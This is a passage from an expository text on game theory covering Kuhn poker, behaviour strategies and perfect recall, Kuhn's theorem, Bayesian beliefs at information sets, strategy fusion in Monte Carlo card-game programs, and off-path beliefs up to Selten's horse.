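Kuhn then discarded the plans that no sensible player needs. Calling a bet with the Jack always loses an extra chip, and folding the King gives up a certain win. Once those plans are gone, Player 1 does at least as well by checking the Queen and then calling a bet as by betting the Queen. Similar arguments remove most of Player 2's plans. This leaves Player 1 with 8 plans and Player 2 with 4, which shrinks the payoff table from 27 × 64 = 1,728 entries to 32.

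### Mixed and behaviour strategies

A player who wants to bluff one time in three can randomize in two ways. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one pure strategy before play begins and follows it to the end. A *behaviour strategy* assigns a probability to each action at each of the player's information sets, and the player makes a new, independent draw whenever play reaches one of these sets.

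Both definitions can also describe what a player's opponents expect. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) note in *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information* that opponents may form a guess about the player's plan for the whole game, or a separate guess about each decision.

Behaviour strategies are much shorter to write down than mixed strategies. In Kuhn poker, a mixed strategy for Player 1 needs 64 probabilities, one for each pure strategy, whereas a behaviour strategy needs six, one for each information set. With 20 information sets and two actions at each, a player has 1,048,576 pure strategies but needs only 20 probabilities for a behaviour strategy.

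*Behavior Strategies in Finite Games* (Thompson, 1952), a RAND Corporation memorandum, gives two reasons to study behaviour strategies. A "player" may be a team whose members cannot agree on a common plan before each play or talk to each other during it, so each member has to randomize alone, as a behaviour strategy describes. Thompson thought it more important that several games had proved easier to solve in behaviour strategies first.

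Mixed strategies seem to offer more than behavioral strategies, because one draw can link choices at different information sets. For example, Player 1 could bluff with the Jack only under plans that also fold the Queen. Behavioral strategies cannot do this because they draw independently at each information set. Whether this difference matters depends on the players' memory.

### Perfect recall

A player has *perfect recall* if they never forget what they knew or did earlier in the game. Kuhn treated this as an assumption that the rules allow each player to remember all their earlier knowledge and choices, a description that Foo and Schipper (2025) quote in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*.

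The formal definition of perfect recall assigns each decision node a record of the earlier information sets, on the way to that node, of the player who moves there. The record lists these sets in order, with the action taken at each. A player has perfect recall if all the nodes in each of their information sets have the same record. A game has perfect recall if every player does.

Kuhn poker meets this condition. When Player 1 holds the Queen and faces a bet after checking, the record at both nodes is "opening with the Queen, check". Player 2 moves only once in a hand, so the record at each of Player 2's nodes is empty.

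The definition of perfect recall concerns only the player's own decisions. The job candidates in Strass's example cannot tell whether the employer approached them first or second, but they still have perfect recall because neither has made a decision before the invitation arrives.

A player can remember all their own actions and still lack perfect recall. Suppose that Player 1 looks at a card, decides whether to check or bet, and then forgets the card. If Player 1 checks and Player 2 bets, Player 1 cannot rule out any of the six deals, so the six nodes form a single information set. The records for these nodes all include the check, but some begin at the opening with the Jack and others at the opening with the Queen or the King. Because the records differ, the game lacks perfect recall. Farina's version of the definition compares only the player's actions, which is equivalent if "check with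 the Jack" and "check with the Queen" count as different actions.

### The theorem and its proof

By Kuhn's theorem (1953), every mixed strategy in a finite game with perfect recall has an *equivalent* behaviour strategy. Two strategies are equivalent if they lead to each node with the same probability, whatever the other players do. This includes the nodes where the game ends, so every player's expected payoff is also the same.

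The proof constructs the behaviour strategy. A pure strategy *allows* an information set if the player's own choices under that strategy do not keep play from getting there. Let w(I) be the total probability that the mixed strategy gives to pure strategies that allow the information set I. Let w(I, a) be the total for those that allow I and also choose action a there. The behaviour strategy then plays a at I with probability

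w(I, a) / w(I).

The division matters because some plans never reach I. Suppose Player 1 mixes three plans for the Queen: check and call with probability 1/2, check and fold with probability 1/4, and bet at once with probability 1/4. Only the plans that begin with a check can reach I, and their total probability is 3/4. At I, Player 1 therefore calls with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.

If w(I) is zero, the formula gives 0/0, and any probabilities will do because the player's own strategy prevents play from reaching I. In this case, NYU's lecture slides *Games in Extensive Form* assign each action the total weight of the pure strategies that choose it at I.

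To see that the formula works, suppose that a player moves twice on the way to some node, choosing a₁ at the information set I₁ and then a₂ at I₂. The behaviour strategy makes both choices with probability

w(I₁, a₁)/w(I₁) × w(I₂, a₂)/w(I₂).

Every plan allows I₁, because the player has made no earlier choice that could prevent it, so w(I₁) = 1. The plans that allow I₂ are exactly those that choose a₁ at I₁, so w(I₂) = w(I₁, a₁). The terms w(I₂) and w(I₁, a₁) therefore cancel, leaving w(I₂, a₂), the probability that the mixed strategy draws a plan with both choices. With more moves, each denominator cancels the numerator before it in the same way. If a denominator is zero, an earlier numerator is zero too, and the node has probability zero under both strategies. The other players' moves and the moves of chance contribute the same factors under both strategies.

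The argument treats w(I₂) as one number, which requires perfect recall. With perfect recall, all the nodes in I₂ have the same record, so the same plans allow each of them. If the records differed, the formula could give different probabilities at different nodes of the same information set. The weights w(I, a) are also the basis of the sequence form, a compact description of strategies that poker programs use.

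Converting a behaviour strategy into a mixed strategy is simpler. Each pure strategy is given a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its choices. Thompson credits Norman Dalkey with proving that this preserves the expected payoffs. The method assumes that no path passes through the same information set twice, which Kuhn's definition of a game requires and perfect recall guarantees. It can fail for an absent-minded player, who cannot tell whether they have already made a decision.

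Later authors relaxed some of the theorem's other assumptions. Heymann and colleagues proved it for players with a continuous range of actions, such as bets of any size. Foo and Schipper extended it to players who may be unaware that some actions exist. A player who cannot conceive of what really happened may invent a false past to explain the present position. For such players, the theorem requires both perfect recall and a further condition that rules out these inventions.

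### Converting one of Kuhn's mixtures

Kuhn's solution for Player 1 includes the following mixed strategy, which is one of many optimal ones:

- With probability 2/3, check and fold the Jack, check and call with the Queen, and bet the King.
- With probability 1/3, bet the Jack, check and fold the Queen, and bet the King.

The conversion formula gives an action for each of Player 1's six information sets:

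| Information set | Weight of plans that allow it | Behaviour strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, opening | 1 | bet with probability 1/3 |
| Jack, after check and bet | 2/3 | always fold |
| Queen, opening | 1 | always check |
| Queen, after check and bet | 1 | call with probability 2/3 |
| King, opening | 1 | always bet |
| King, after check and bet | 0 | anything |

In short, Player 1 bets the Jack one time in three, calls with the Queen two times in three, and always bets the King.

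Under the mixed strategy, Player 1 never has a plan to both bluff with the Jack and call with the Queen. The behaviour strategy loses this correlation because it makes the two choices independent, so they occur together with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The next table compares these two strategies with another of Kuhn's optimal mixtures, in which Player 1 bluffs with the Jack only under a plan that also includes calling with the Queen. In every plan, Player 1 opens by checking with the Queen and betting with the King.

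| Plan | First mixture | Other mixture | Independent draws | Player 1's total over the six deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and fold Jack, call with Queen | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | −1 |
| Bet Jack, fold Queen | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Bet Jack, call with Queen | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0 |
| Check and fold Jack, fold Queen | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0 |

The last column gives the results against a Player 2 who bets and calls only with the King. All three ways of randomizing have an average total of −1/3 over the six deals, or a loss of 1/18 of a chip per deal. For example, the average for the independent draws is 4/9 × (−1) + 1/9 × 1 = −1/3.

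They agree because Player 1 holds only one card in a hand, so no path through the tree contains both a decision with the Jack and a decision with the Queen. Play therefore depends only on how often Player 1 bets the Jack and how often Player 1 calls with the Queen, and these frequencies are the same in all three columns. Many mixed strategies can thus correspond to one behaviour strategy. For instance, Kuhn's list of twelve basic optimal mixtures for Player 1 yields only seven different behaviour strategies.

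The link between the Jack and Queen decisions would matter if Player 1 drew one plan and kept it for two hands. Suppose Player 1 uses the first mixture and bets the Jack in the first hand, and Player 2 calls and sees the card. Player 2 can then work out that Player 1 will fold the Queen in the second hand. The two hands together form a larger game, in which one path can contain both decisions, and the theorem applies to that game as well. The formula gives a behaviour strategy that keeps the link by making the second choice depend on the first. Player 1 always folds the Queen in the second hand after betting the Jack in the first, and always calls with it after checking the Jack.

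### When a player forgets

A one-player game with no chance moves is enough to show what goes wrong without perfect recall. The player chooses L or R, forgets the choice, and then chooses l or r. The two nodes at the second decision form one information set, although their records differ.

Consider the mixed strategy that plays Ll and Rr with probability 1/2 each. No behaviour strategy matches it. Suppose one did, with L having probability p and l having probability q:

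1. The ending Lr must have probability p(1 − q) = 0, so either p = 0 or q = 1.
2. If p = 0, then Ll has probability 0, and if q = 1, then Rr has probability 0, but both should have probability 1/2.

Both plans allow play to reach the second information set, so the formula gives l a probability of 1/2 there. L also has probability 1/2, so each of the four endings has probability 1/4.

The mixed strategy lets the player recover the forgotten choice. To carry out the plan Rr, the player has to remember at the second decision which plan the draw selected, and can infer from it that the first choice was R. The thesis *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* explains that, without perfect recall, a strategy can carry information that the information partition lacks, and that adding this information to the partition produces one that satisfies perfect recall.

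The same thing happens when Player 1 forgets the card in Kuhn poker. Suppose one plan is to check only the Queen and call a bet, another is to check only the Jack and fold to a bet, and Player 1 picks one of these plans at random. When facing a bet, Player 1 no longer remembers the card but can deduce it from the plan. But a behaviour strategy has to call with the same probability for either card.

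Thompson proved that every game without perfect recall has a mixed strategy with no equivalent behaviour strategy, at least if every decision offers two or more actions. Kuhn also proved this converse of his theorem in his paper, though Foo and Schipper remark that most textbooks prove only that perfect recall is sufficient for every mixed strategy to have an equivalent behaviour strategy. Maschler, Solan and Zamir point out in their textbook *Game Theory* (2013) that without perfect recall some behaviour strategies may also have no equivalent mixed strategy.

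A player may lose nothing when a strategy has no equivalent. In the game with L and R, a forgetful player with no opponent can choose the best ending with certainty. The lack of an equivalent can matter when there is an opponent, as in an exercise by Osborne and Rubinstein. Player 1 chooses L or R, Player 2 chooses left or right without seeing that choice, and Player 1, who has forgotten their first choice and has not seen Player 2's, then chooses l or r. Player 2 pays Player 1 one dollar if the three choices are all left or all right, and nothing otherwise.

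By mixing Ll and Rr equally, Player 1 wins half the time whatever Player 2 does. With a behaviour strategy, Player 1 wins with probability pq if Player 2 chooses left and (1 − p)(1 − q) if Player 2 chooses right. The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. Player 1 can therefore guarantee at most a quarter of a dollar on average, which p = q = 1/2 achieves.

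Thompson's idea of a team shows what this means in practice. Suppose two partners in separate rooms make Player 1's two choices. They can expect half a dollar if they toss one coin together beforehand, but can guarantee only a quarter if each has to toss their own.

The game also has no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies. If Player 2 is more likely to choose left, Player 1's best response is to play L and l with certainty, and if right is more likely, it is to play R and r with certainty. If the two are equally likely, both of these are best responses and any other behaviour strategy is worse. Player 1's best response is therefore always predictable, so Player 2 does best by choosing the opposite direction, and Player 1 would then want to switch. Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In games with perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem guarantees that such an equilibrium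 has an equivalent in behaviour strategies, so the players can randomize separately at each information set.

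## The expected utility of an action at an information set

Players who can randomize separately at each information set can also evaluate their actions one set at a time. The value of an action at a single node is the expected payoff that follows from it, but the same action may win from one node of an information set and lose from another.

The player can still average over the nodes. Let v(h, a) be the player's expected payoff from taking action a at node h, given how everyone plays afterwards. Let μ(h) be the player's belief in h, the probability they assign to being at that node. The value of a at the information set I is then

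v(I, a) = Σ μ(h) × v(h, a),

where the sum runs over the nodes h in I. The best action is the one with the highest value. A random mixture of actions is worth an average of their values, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Players who know how their opponents play therefore never need to randomize, as Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*.

### Beliefs from Bayes' rule

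The reach probability of a node, r(h), is the product of the probabilities of all the moves on the way to it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a possibility given some evidence is its share of the total probability of everything that fits the evidence. The evidence here is that play has reached I, so

μ(h) = r(h) / Σ r(h′),

where the sum runs over all the nodes h′ in I.

The moves behind a reach probability belong to chance, to the opponents and to the player who is now deciding. Take Player 1 with the Queen, who has checked and now faces a bet. Suppose that Player 1 checks the Queen with probability c, and that after a check Player 2 bets the Jack with probability x and the King with probability y. The two nodes have the reach probabilities

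r(QJ) = 1/6 × c × x and r(QK) = 1/6 × c × y,

so Player 1's belief that Player 2 has the Jack is x/(x + y). Player 1's own factor c has cancelled. It affects how often this situation comes up, but not which card Player 2 is likely to hold when it does.

Perfect recall guarantees this cancellation, because the player's record of earlier choices, and so their own factor, is the same at every node of the set. What remains is

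μ(h) = (chance's factor × opponents' factor at h) / (the sum of these products over I).

Without perfect recall, the probabilities of the nodes in an information set can depend on the player's own strategy. Suppose Player 1 forgets their card after checking, and Player 2 answers a check by betting every King, a third of the Jacks and no Queens. When Player 1 faces a bet, the probability that they hold the King is 1/8 if they check every card, and 0 if they always open by betting the King.

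*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) builds the cancellation into its definition by weighting each node only by the probabilities of the moves that chance and the other players make to reach it. This definition still works after a player's own mistake. If Player 1 always bets the Queen, c is 0 and Bayes' rule gives 0/0, but x/(x + y) is still the right belief after an accidental check. The formula fails only when chance and the opponents have zero probability of making the moves that lead to the information set, and the player then needs another source of beliefs.

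The probabilities of the opponents' earlier moves do not cancel, which is the main difference from chess. Schmid illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where the player who moves second in the tree has one information set with three nodes. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the best reply is rock, worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Against probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is paper, worth 0.1. To find the best reply, a chess player needs to know only how the opponent will play from now on, but a poker player also needs to know how the opponent would have played each possible hand so far.

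Computing a best response therefore takes two passes through the tree. The first pass starts at the root and multiplies the probabilities of chance's and the opponent's moves to get the weight of each node. The second works back from the endings, as backward induction does, but chooses one action for each information set by comparing the actions' weighted average utilities.

### A Queen facing a bet

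Suppose Player 2 holds the Queen and Player 1 has bet. Player 2's information set has two nodes, one where Player 1 has the Jack and one where Player 1 has the King. Let p be the probability Player 2 assigns to Player 1 having the Jack.

| Player 2's action | Payoff against the Jack | Payoff against the King | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Call | 2 | −2 | 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 |

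Calling is better than folding when 4p − 2 > −1, which means p > 1/4. Poker players get the same threshold from the size of the pot. After the bet, the pot holds 3 chips and a call costs 1, so Player 2 risks 1 chip to win 3 and breaks even by winning one time in four.

With an ante of a and a bet of b, folding loses a and calling wins or loses a + b, so calling is better than folding when the player's probability of winning exceeds b/(2a + 2b). This threshold is 1/3 for a bet the size of the pot, and it approaches 1/2 as the bet grows.

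The belief p depends on how Player 1 plays. If Player 1 opens by betting the Jack with probability α and the King with probability γ, then

p = (1/6 × α) / (1/6 × α + 1/6 × γ) = α/(α + γ).

Before the bet, Player 1 was equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. The bet changes those odds only if Player 1 bets one card more often than the other. Calling is right when Player 1 bluffs with the Jack more than a third as often as they bet the King (α > γ/3).

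| Player 1's style | α | γ | p | Value of folding | Value of calling | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Fold |
| Bets every hand | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | Call |
| Plays an equilibrium strategy | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | Either |
| Bluffs as often, but bets only half of the Kings | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | −1 | −2/5 | Call |

Player 2 has the same card and sees the same bet in every row, but the best action is not always the same. It depends on more than how often Player 1 bluffs. In the last row, Player 1 bluffs no more often than the equilibrium player, but their bet is more likely to be a bluff because they often check the King.

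A player who does not know α and γ has to estimate them, but errors near the threshold lose little. If Player 1 always bets the King and bluffs with the Jack 30% of the time, a call is worth about −1.08. If the bluffing rate is 36%, a call is worth about −0.94. The best action switches from folding to calling, but in either case the wrong choice loses less than a tenth of a chip compared with the right one. Calling against a player who never bluffs loses a whole chip more than folding.

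### Ranges

Poker players call the probability distribution over a player's possible hands, given how they have played, that player's *range*. In the equilibrium strategy in the table, Player 1 bets with a third of the Jacks, no Queens and all of the Kings. Someone who has seen no cards would put Player 1's range after a bet at 1/4 Jacks and 3/4 Kings. After a check, it is 2/5 Jacks and 3/5 Queens.

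Player 2 combines this range with their own card. If Player 2 holds the Queen, the proportions stay at 1/4 and 3/4, because Player 1's betting range contains no Queens. If Player 2 holds the Jack or the King, they know that Player 1 has the other of those two cards.

Ranges are a compact way to store beliefs. In Texas hold'em, where each player has two private cards, there are 1,326 possible hands for one player and 1,624,350 ways to deal hands to two players. The probability of each deal is the product of a factor for chance and one for each player. As Schmid explains, a player's factor depends only on that player's own cards, because the player acts without seeing the opponent's cards. Two lists of 1,326 numbers, together with the known probabilities of the deal, are therefore enough to calculate the beliefs about all 1,624,350 deals.

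The theory treats ranges as known, but real players have to guess them. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, describe a hand of five-card stud, in which each player has four cards face up and one face down. Player 1 shows 5, 6, 7 and 8, and Player 2 shows 2, 3 and two Kings. Player 1 wins with a hidden 4 or 9, which completes a straight, and loses with anything else. Player 2 can see nine cards, including her own hidden one. Of the other 43, eight (about 19%) would give Player 1 the win, or seven (about 16%) if her hidden card is a 4.

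That calculation uses only the cards. Player 1 has also bet through three earlier rounds, and would have played some hidden cards differently from others. Ferguson and Ferguson call the probability that takes this betting into account "an extraordinarily complex entity" and doubt that two players would ever arrive at the same figure.

### The complete solution of Kuhn poker

In equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so each player's beliefs must come from the strategy the other really uses. Kuhn set aside the plans that no player needs, which left only five probabilities to find:

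- α: Player 1 opens by betting the Jack.
- β: Player 1 calls with the Queen after checking and facing a bet.
- γ: Player 1 opens by betting the King.
- ξ: Player 2 bets the Jack after a check.
- η: Player 2 calls a bet with the Queen.

The other choices are fixed. Nobody calls with the Jack or folds the King. Both players check the Queen when they have the chance, and Player 2 bets the King after a check. The optimal strategies are then

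α = γ/3, β = γ/3 + 1/3, with γ anywhere from 0 to 1, and ξ = η = 1/3.

The value of the game is −1/18, so Player 1 loses an average of one chip in 18 deals.

These numbers follow from what Ferguson and Ferguson call the indifference principle. A player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must expect the same value from both, or they would drop the worse one. Each player's probabilities must therefore make the other player indifferent. Player 2 can call with the Queen a third of the time only if folding and calling have the same expected value, which requires α = γ/3.

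Player 1 faces the same decision with the Queen after a check and a bet. Folding is worth −1 and calling is worth 4p − 2. Player 2 always bets the King, so p is now ξ/(ξ + 1). The two actions are worth the same when p = 1/4, which gives ξ = 1/3.

With the Jack at the opening, Player 1 loses 1 by checking, whatever Player 2 does, because Player 1 folds to a bet. A bluff loses 2 against the King. Against the Queen it wins 1 when Player 2 folds and loses 2 when Player 2 calls, an average of 1 − 3η. The two cards are equally likely, so bluffing is worth

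1/2 × (1 − 3η) + 1/2 × (−2) = −(1 + 3η)/2,

which equals −1 when η = 1/3.

The remaining condition concerns Player 2, who holds the Jack after Player 1 has checked. Player 1 always checks the Queen but checks the King only with probability 1 − γ, so Player 2's belief in the Queen is q = 1/(2 − γ). Checking loses 1. A bluff loses 2 against the King and is worth 1 − 3β on average against the Queen, so its value is

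q(1 − 3β) − 2(1 − q).

This equals −1 when 3q(1 − β) = 1, which gives β = γ/3 + 1/3. If Player 1 bets the King more often, the hands Player 1 checks are weaker on average, so Player 1 must call with the Queen more often to keep Player 2 from bluffing.

No equation determines γ, because betting and checking the King both have an expected utility of 7/6 for Player 1. If Player 1 bets, Player 2 folds the Jack and calls with the Queen a third of the time, so Player 1 wins 1 against the Jack and an average of 4/3 against the Queen. If Player 1 checks, Player 2 bluffs with the Jack a third of the time, so Player 1 wins an average of 4/3 against the Jack and 1 against the Queen.

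Player 1's average payoff is therefore −1 with the Jack and 7/6 with the King. With the Queen, checking and folding to a bet is worth −1/3, which is better than the −1/2 from betting. The three cards are equally likely, so the value of the game is

(−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18.

Player 1's choice of γ does affect Player 2's results with particular cards. Player 2 averages −1 with the Jack, −γ/3 with the Queen and 7/6 + γ/3 with the King. When Player 1 bets the King more often, Player 2 does worse with the Queen and better with the King by the same amount. Schmid points out that this can happen in general. The value of a zero-sum game is unique, but the value of holding a particular hand can differ between optimal strategies.

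Player 1's optimal mixed strategies form a five-dimensional set, but Kuhn shows that they "collapse" to the one-parameter family above when written as behaviour strategies, described by α, β and γ. The family runs from γ = 0, where Player 1 never bets first and calls with a third of the Queens, to γ = 1, where Player 1 bluffs with a third of the Jacks.

### Why the Queen calls so rarely

Ferguson and Ferguson's basic model of a poker ending looks almost the same as the situation of Player 2's Queen. Player 1 has a sure winner with probability P and a sure loser otherwise, and may check or bet. Player 2 may call or fold. If P is not too high, Player 1 always bets the winner and bets the loser with probability

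b/(2a + b) × P/(1 − P),

while Player 2 folds with probability b/(2a + b). With equal ante and bet and P = 1/2, Player 1 bluffs a third of the time, as in Kuhn poker. But Player 2 calls two thirds of the time, and Kuhn's Queen calls only one third.

The difference comes from the King. In the basic model, Player 2 has only one kind of hand, so all the calls must come from that hand. In Kuhn poker, a Player 1 who bluffs with the Jack faces the King half the time, and Player 2 always calls with the King. If Player 2 calls with the Queen a third of the time, the overall probability of a call is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. This overall probability is what deters Player 1 from bluffing.

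In the basic model, Player 2 should also always fold if P is high enough. When the ante and bet are equal, this happens once P reaches 3/4. Even if Player 1 bets every losing hand, at most a quarter of the bets are bluffs, which is no more than the threshold for calling.

### Changing the size of the bet

Kuhn also solved the game for other bets and antes. The freedom to choose γ depends on the bet equaling the ante.

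| Bet b and ante a | Player 1 with the King | Player 1 with the Jack | Player 2 with the Jack after a check | Value for Player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b < a | Always bets | Bluffs with probability b/(2a + b) | Bluffs with probability b/(2a + b) | −b²/(6(2a + b)) |
| b = a | Bets with any probability γ | Bluffs with probability γ/3 | Bluffs with probability 1/3 | −a/18 |
| a < b < 2a | Always checks | Never bluffs | Bluffs with probability b/(2a + b) | −b(2a − b)/(6(2a + b)) |
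| b ≥ 2a | Always checks | Never bluffs | Never bluffs | 0 |

With the King, Player 1 can win extra chips by betting and getting called by Player 2's Queen, or by checking and letting Player 2 bluff with the Jack. As the bet b grows, Player 2 calls less often with the Queen, with probability (2a − b)/(2a + b) when b < a, and bluffs more often with the Jack. Betting the King is therefore better when b < a, checking is better when b > a, and the two are equal when b = a.

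Player 1 does not come out ahead at any bet size. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to having to act first. When Player 1 checks, Player 2 learns something about Player 1's card before deciding whether to bet.

### Strategy fusion

The value formula averages over the nodes and then picks the best action. Reversing the order, by finding the best action at each node as if the player could see it and then averaging the results, can give the wrong value. For example, suppose a player can either take a safe payoff of 0.5 or name the face of a hidden coin, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. If the coin is fair, naming a face has an expected payoff of 0, so the best action is to take the 0.5, but the reversed order gives a value of 1 because it assumes the player always names the correct face.

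The player cannot see the coin, so naming heads is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0, and so is naming tails. Going on is therefore worth 0, which is less than the safe payoff of 1/2. Averaging the best payoff for each side of the coin gives 1 instead, because it assumes the player names heads when the coin shows heads and tails when it shows tails. A player who relies on this shortcut goes on and gives up half a unit on average.

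This error is *strategy fusion*, a name that comes from Frank and Basin (1998), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*. The shortcut combines two different strategies, "say heads" and "say tails", into one that no player could carry out. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, define it exactly: a strategy creates strategy fusion at an information set if it plays differently at two of the set's nodes. In terms of values, the shortcut computes the average of the best payoffs,

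Σ μ(h) × max v(h, a),

where the maximum is over the actions a. This is never less than the true value of the set, max Σ μ(h) × v(h, a), because choosing separately at each node can only help.

The same happens with Player 1's Queen in Kuhn poker. Suppose Player 1 is deciding whether to check and needs the value of facing a bet afterwards. Player 2's betting range is 1/4 Jacks and 3/4 Kings. Under the shortcut, Player 1 calls against the Jack and folds against the King, which is worth 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × (−1) = −1/4. The true value is −1, whether Player 1 calls or folds.

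Many card-game programs use this shortcut because solving a game with all the cards face up is much easier. The method, *perfect information Monte Carlo*, repeatedly deals the unseen cards at random, consistent with what the player has seen. It solves each deal as a game of perfect information and chooses the move with the best average result. It compares immediate moves correctly, since it gives each move one average over all the deals. The fusion happens at later decisions, which it solves separately in each deal. Dealing more hands does not help. In the coin game, for example, the average is exactly 1 however often the program tosses the coin.

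The shortcut also makes information look worthless. Suppose the player in the coin game can pay 0.1 to look before naming the face. Looking is worth 0.9, more than any other option, but the shortcut values going on without looking at 1, so it never recommends paying to look. Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, report that the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made this criticism under the name "averaging over clairvoyance" and added that such a program never tries to hide its own information either.

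Strategy fusion can make an action look worse than it is when the opponent is treated as seeing everything. Arjonilla and colleagues give the first player in rock-paper-scissors the extra choice of leaving the game for a payoff of −0.6. Playing is worth 0, since the opponent cannot see the first player's move. But solving each node separately lets the opponent answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, so playing appears to be worth −1. The first player therefore leaves and gets −0.6 instead of 0.

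### When the error matters

Overvaluing an option does not always change the decision. If the safe payoff in the coin game were −0.5, the shortcut would still value going on at 1 instead of 0, but going on would be the right choice anyway. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) gives two conditions for a mistake. One part of the tree must have moves that are good in some worlds and bad in others, and another part must offer something reliably better.

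The bridge program GIB got most of its strength from this method, and by 2001 it was roughly as good as human experts. Long and colleagues wanted to know why the method worked so well despite its mistakes, so they measured how much the mistakes mattered in Skat, a three-player card game. In about 15% of games, the result was still open with three tricks to play. In a sample of 3,000 such endings, the method lost 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a near-equilibrium solution. Averaged over all deals, the loss is about 0.06 points, or 11 points in a tournament of 180 deals, where luck alone produces a standard deviation of 778.

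They then generated artificial game trees and played the method against an equilibrium strategy. The method did worst when players could often still change the outcome with their last move. That is uncommon in trick-taking games, where each card played also reveals information, so information sets shrink quickly. Poker players keep their cards hidden until the end, so strategy fusion can cause more errors. These results explain why the method works in Skat and bridge, but the Skat figure covers only the last three tricks.

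The shortcut does worse on harder bridge problems. Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998), in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, tested it on a large set of problems from an expert text. It solved 66% of them, while a method they designed to reduce strategy fusion solved over 95% and revealed five errors in the text.

One remedy is to use perfect-information solutions only below a chosen depth. Arjonilla and colleagues build the first few moves of the game as a tree of information sets, then solve this upper part without fusion. They prove that increasing the depth never increases the number of information sets with strategy fusion, and that in a finite game a large enough depth removes it. The proof does not measure how many points a player loses at each of these information sets.

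Cowling and colleagues search a single tree whose nodes are information sets, combining the results of each action across all the possible worlds. In a game like the coin example, this correctly values going on at 0. Their method did better than the shortcut in a version of noughts and crosses where players cannot see each other's pieces, and about as well in the Chinese card game Dou Di Zhu.

Their programs still gave every node in the current information set the same weight, on the grounds that players of these games can seldom infer much from an opponent's moves. Frank and Basin treated the resulting error in the beliefs as a separate problem called *non-locality*. An opponent who knows the hidden cards can steer play away from some nodes, which makes those nodes less likely. Poker players, however, can infer a great deal from a bet. If Player 2 held a Queen and weighted the nodes equally,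 they would put the chance that Player 1 has a Jack at 1/2 after every bet and value calling at 0, even against a Player 1 who never bluffs, where calling loses 2.

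## Beliefs at information sets that play does not reach

Bayes' rule gives no belief at an information set that the other players' strategies keep play from reaching. In Kuhn poker, let α and γ be the probabilities that Player 1 opens with a bet when holding the Jack and the King. In the optimal strategy with γ = 0, Player 1 never opens with a bet. Player 2 then never faces a bet, so play never reaches three of the twelve information sets. If Player 1 bet anyway and Player 2 held the Queen, Bayes' rule would give the probability that Player 1 has the Jack as α/(α + γ) = 0/0, which is undefined.

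Player 2's plan for these sets still matters because it determines whether Player 1 is right never to bet. Suppose Player 2 would always fold the Jack, always call with the King, and call with the Queen with probability η.

| Player 1's card | Value of betting | Value of checking | Betting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −(1 + 3η)/2 | −1 | η < 1/3 |
| King | 1 + η/2 | 7/6 | η > 1/3 |

If η, the probability that Player 2 calls with the Queen, were below 1/3, Player 1 would start bluffing with the Jack. If it were above 1/3, Player 1 would start betting the King. Checking is best with both cards only when η is exactly 1/3.

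Player 2 is willing to mix only if they believe Player 1 holds the Jack with probability exactly 1/4, the threshold for calling. Player 1's actual play does not determine this belief, but it is consistent with the rest of the family. For every γ above 0, Player 1 bets the Jack a third as often as the King, so the belief is 1/4 however small γ becomes.

### What Nash equilibrium leaves open

Kuhn showed that Player 2 has only one optimal strategy when the bet equals the ante, so Nash equilibrium alone determines how Player 2 would respond to a bet, even if Player 1 never bets. When the bet is at least twice the ante, Player 1 always checks, and Kuhn remarked that Player 2 can then vary their strategy a good deal, so equilibrium alone no longer determines the response.

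For example, let the ante be 1 and the bet 4. Player 1 checks every card and calls only with the King. After a check, Player 2 bets only the King. Player 2 would always fold the Jack and the Queen to a bet, and would fold the King one time in three. A bluff with the Jack wins 1 against the Queen and averages 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−5) = −3 against the King, so it is worth −1, the same as checking. Betting the Queen or the King doesn't help Player 1 either. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although Player 2 plans to sometimes fold the best card in the pack. That plan doesn't lower Player 2's payoff because Player 1 never bets.

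A similar problem arose with the monopolist who threatened a price war. One remedy is *subgame perfect* equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single node and does not cut through any information set. This rules out the price war but has no effect in Kuhn poker. Every information set there joins nodes from two different deals, so the only subgame is the whole game.

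### Selten's horse

Reinhard Selten, who had introduced subgame perfection, exposed this gap in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) and admitted that he had used the word "perfect" too early. His example, known as Selten's horse, has three players. Player 1 goes down or across. If Player 1 goes across, Player 2 goes down or across. If both go across, the game ends. If either goes down, Player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which of them went down.

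| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to Players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| across | across | | 1, 1, 1 |
| across | down | left | 4, 4, 0 |
| across | down | right | 0, 0, 1 |
| down | | left | 3, 2, 2 |
| down | | right | 0, 0, 0 |

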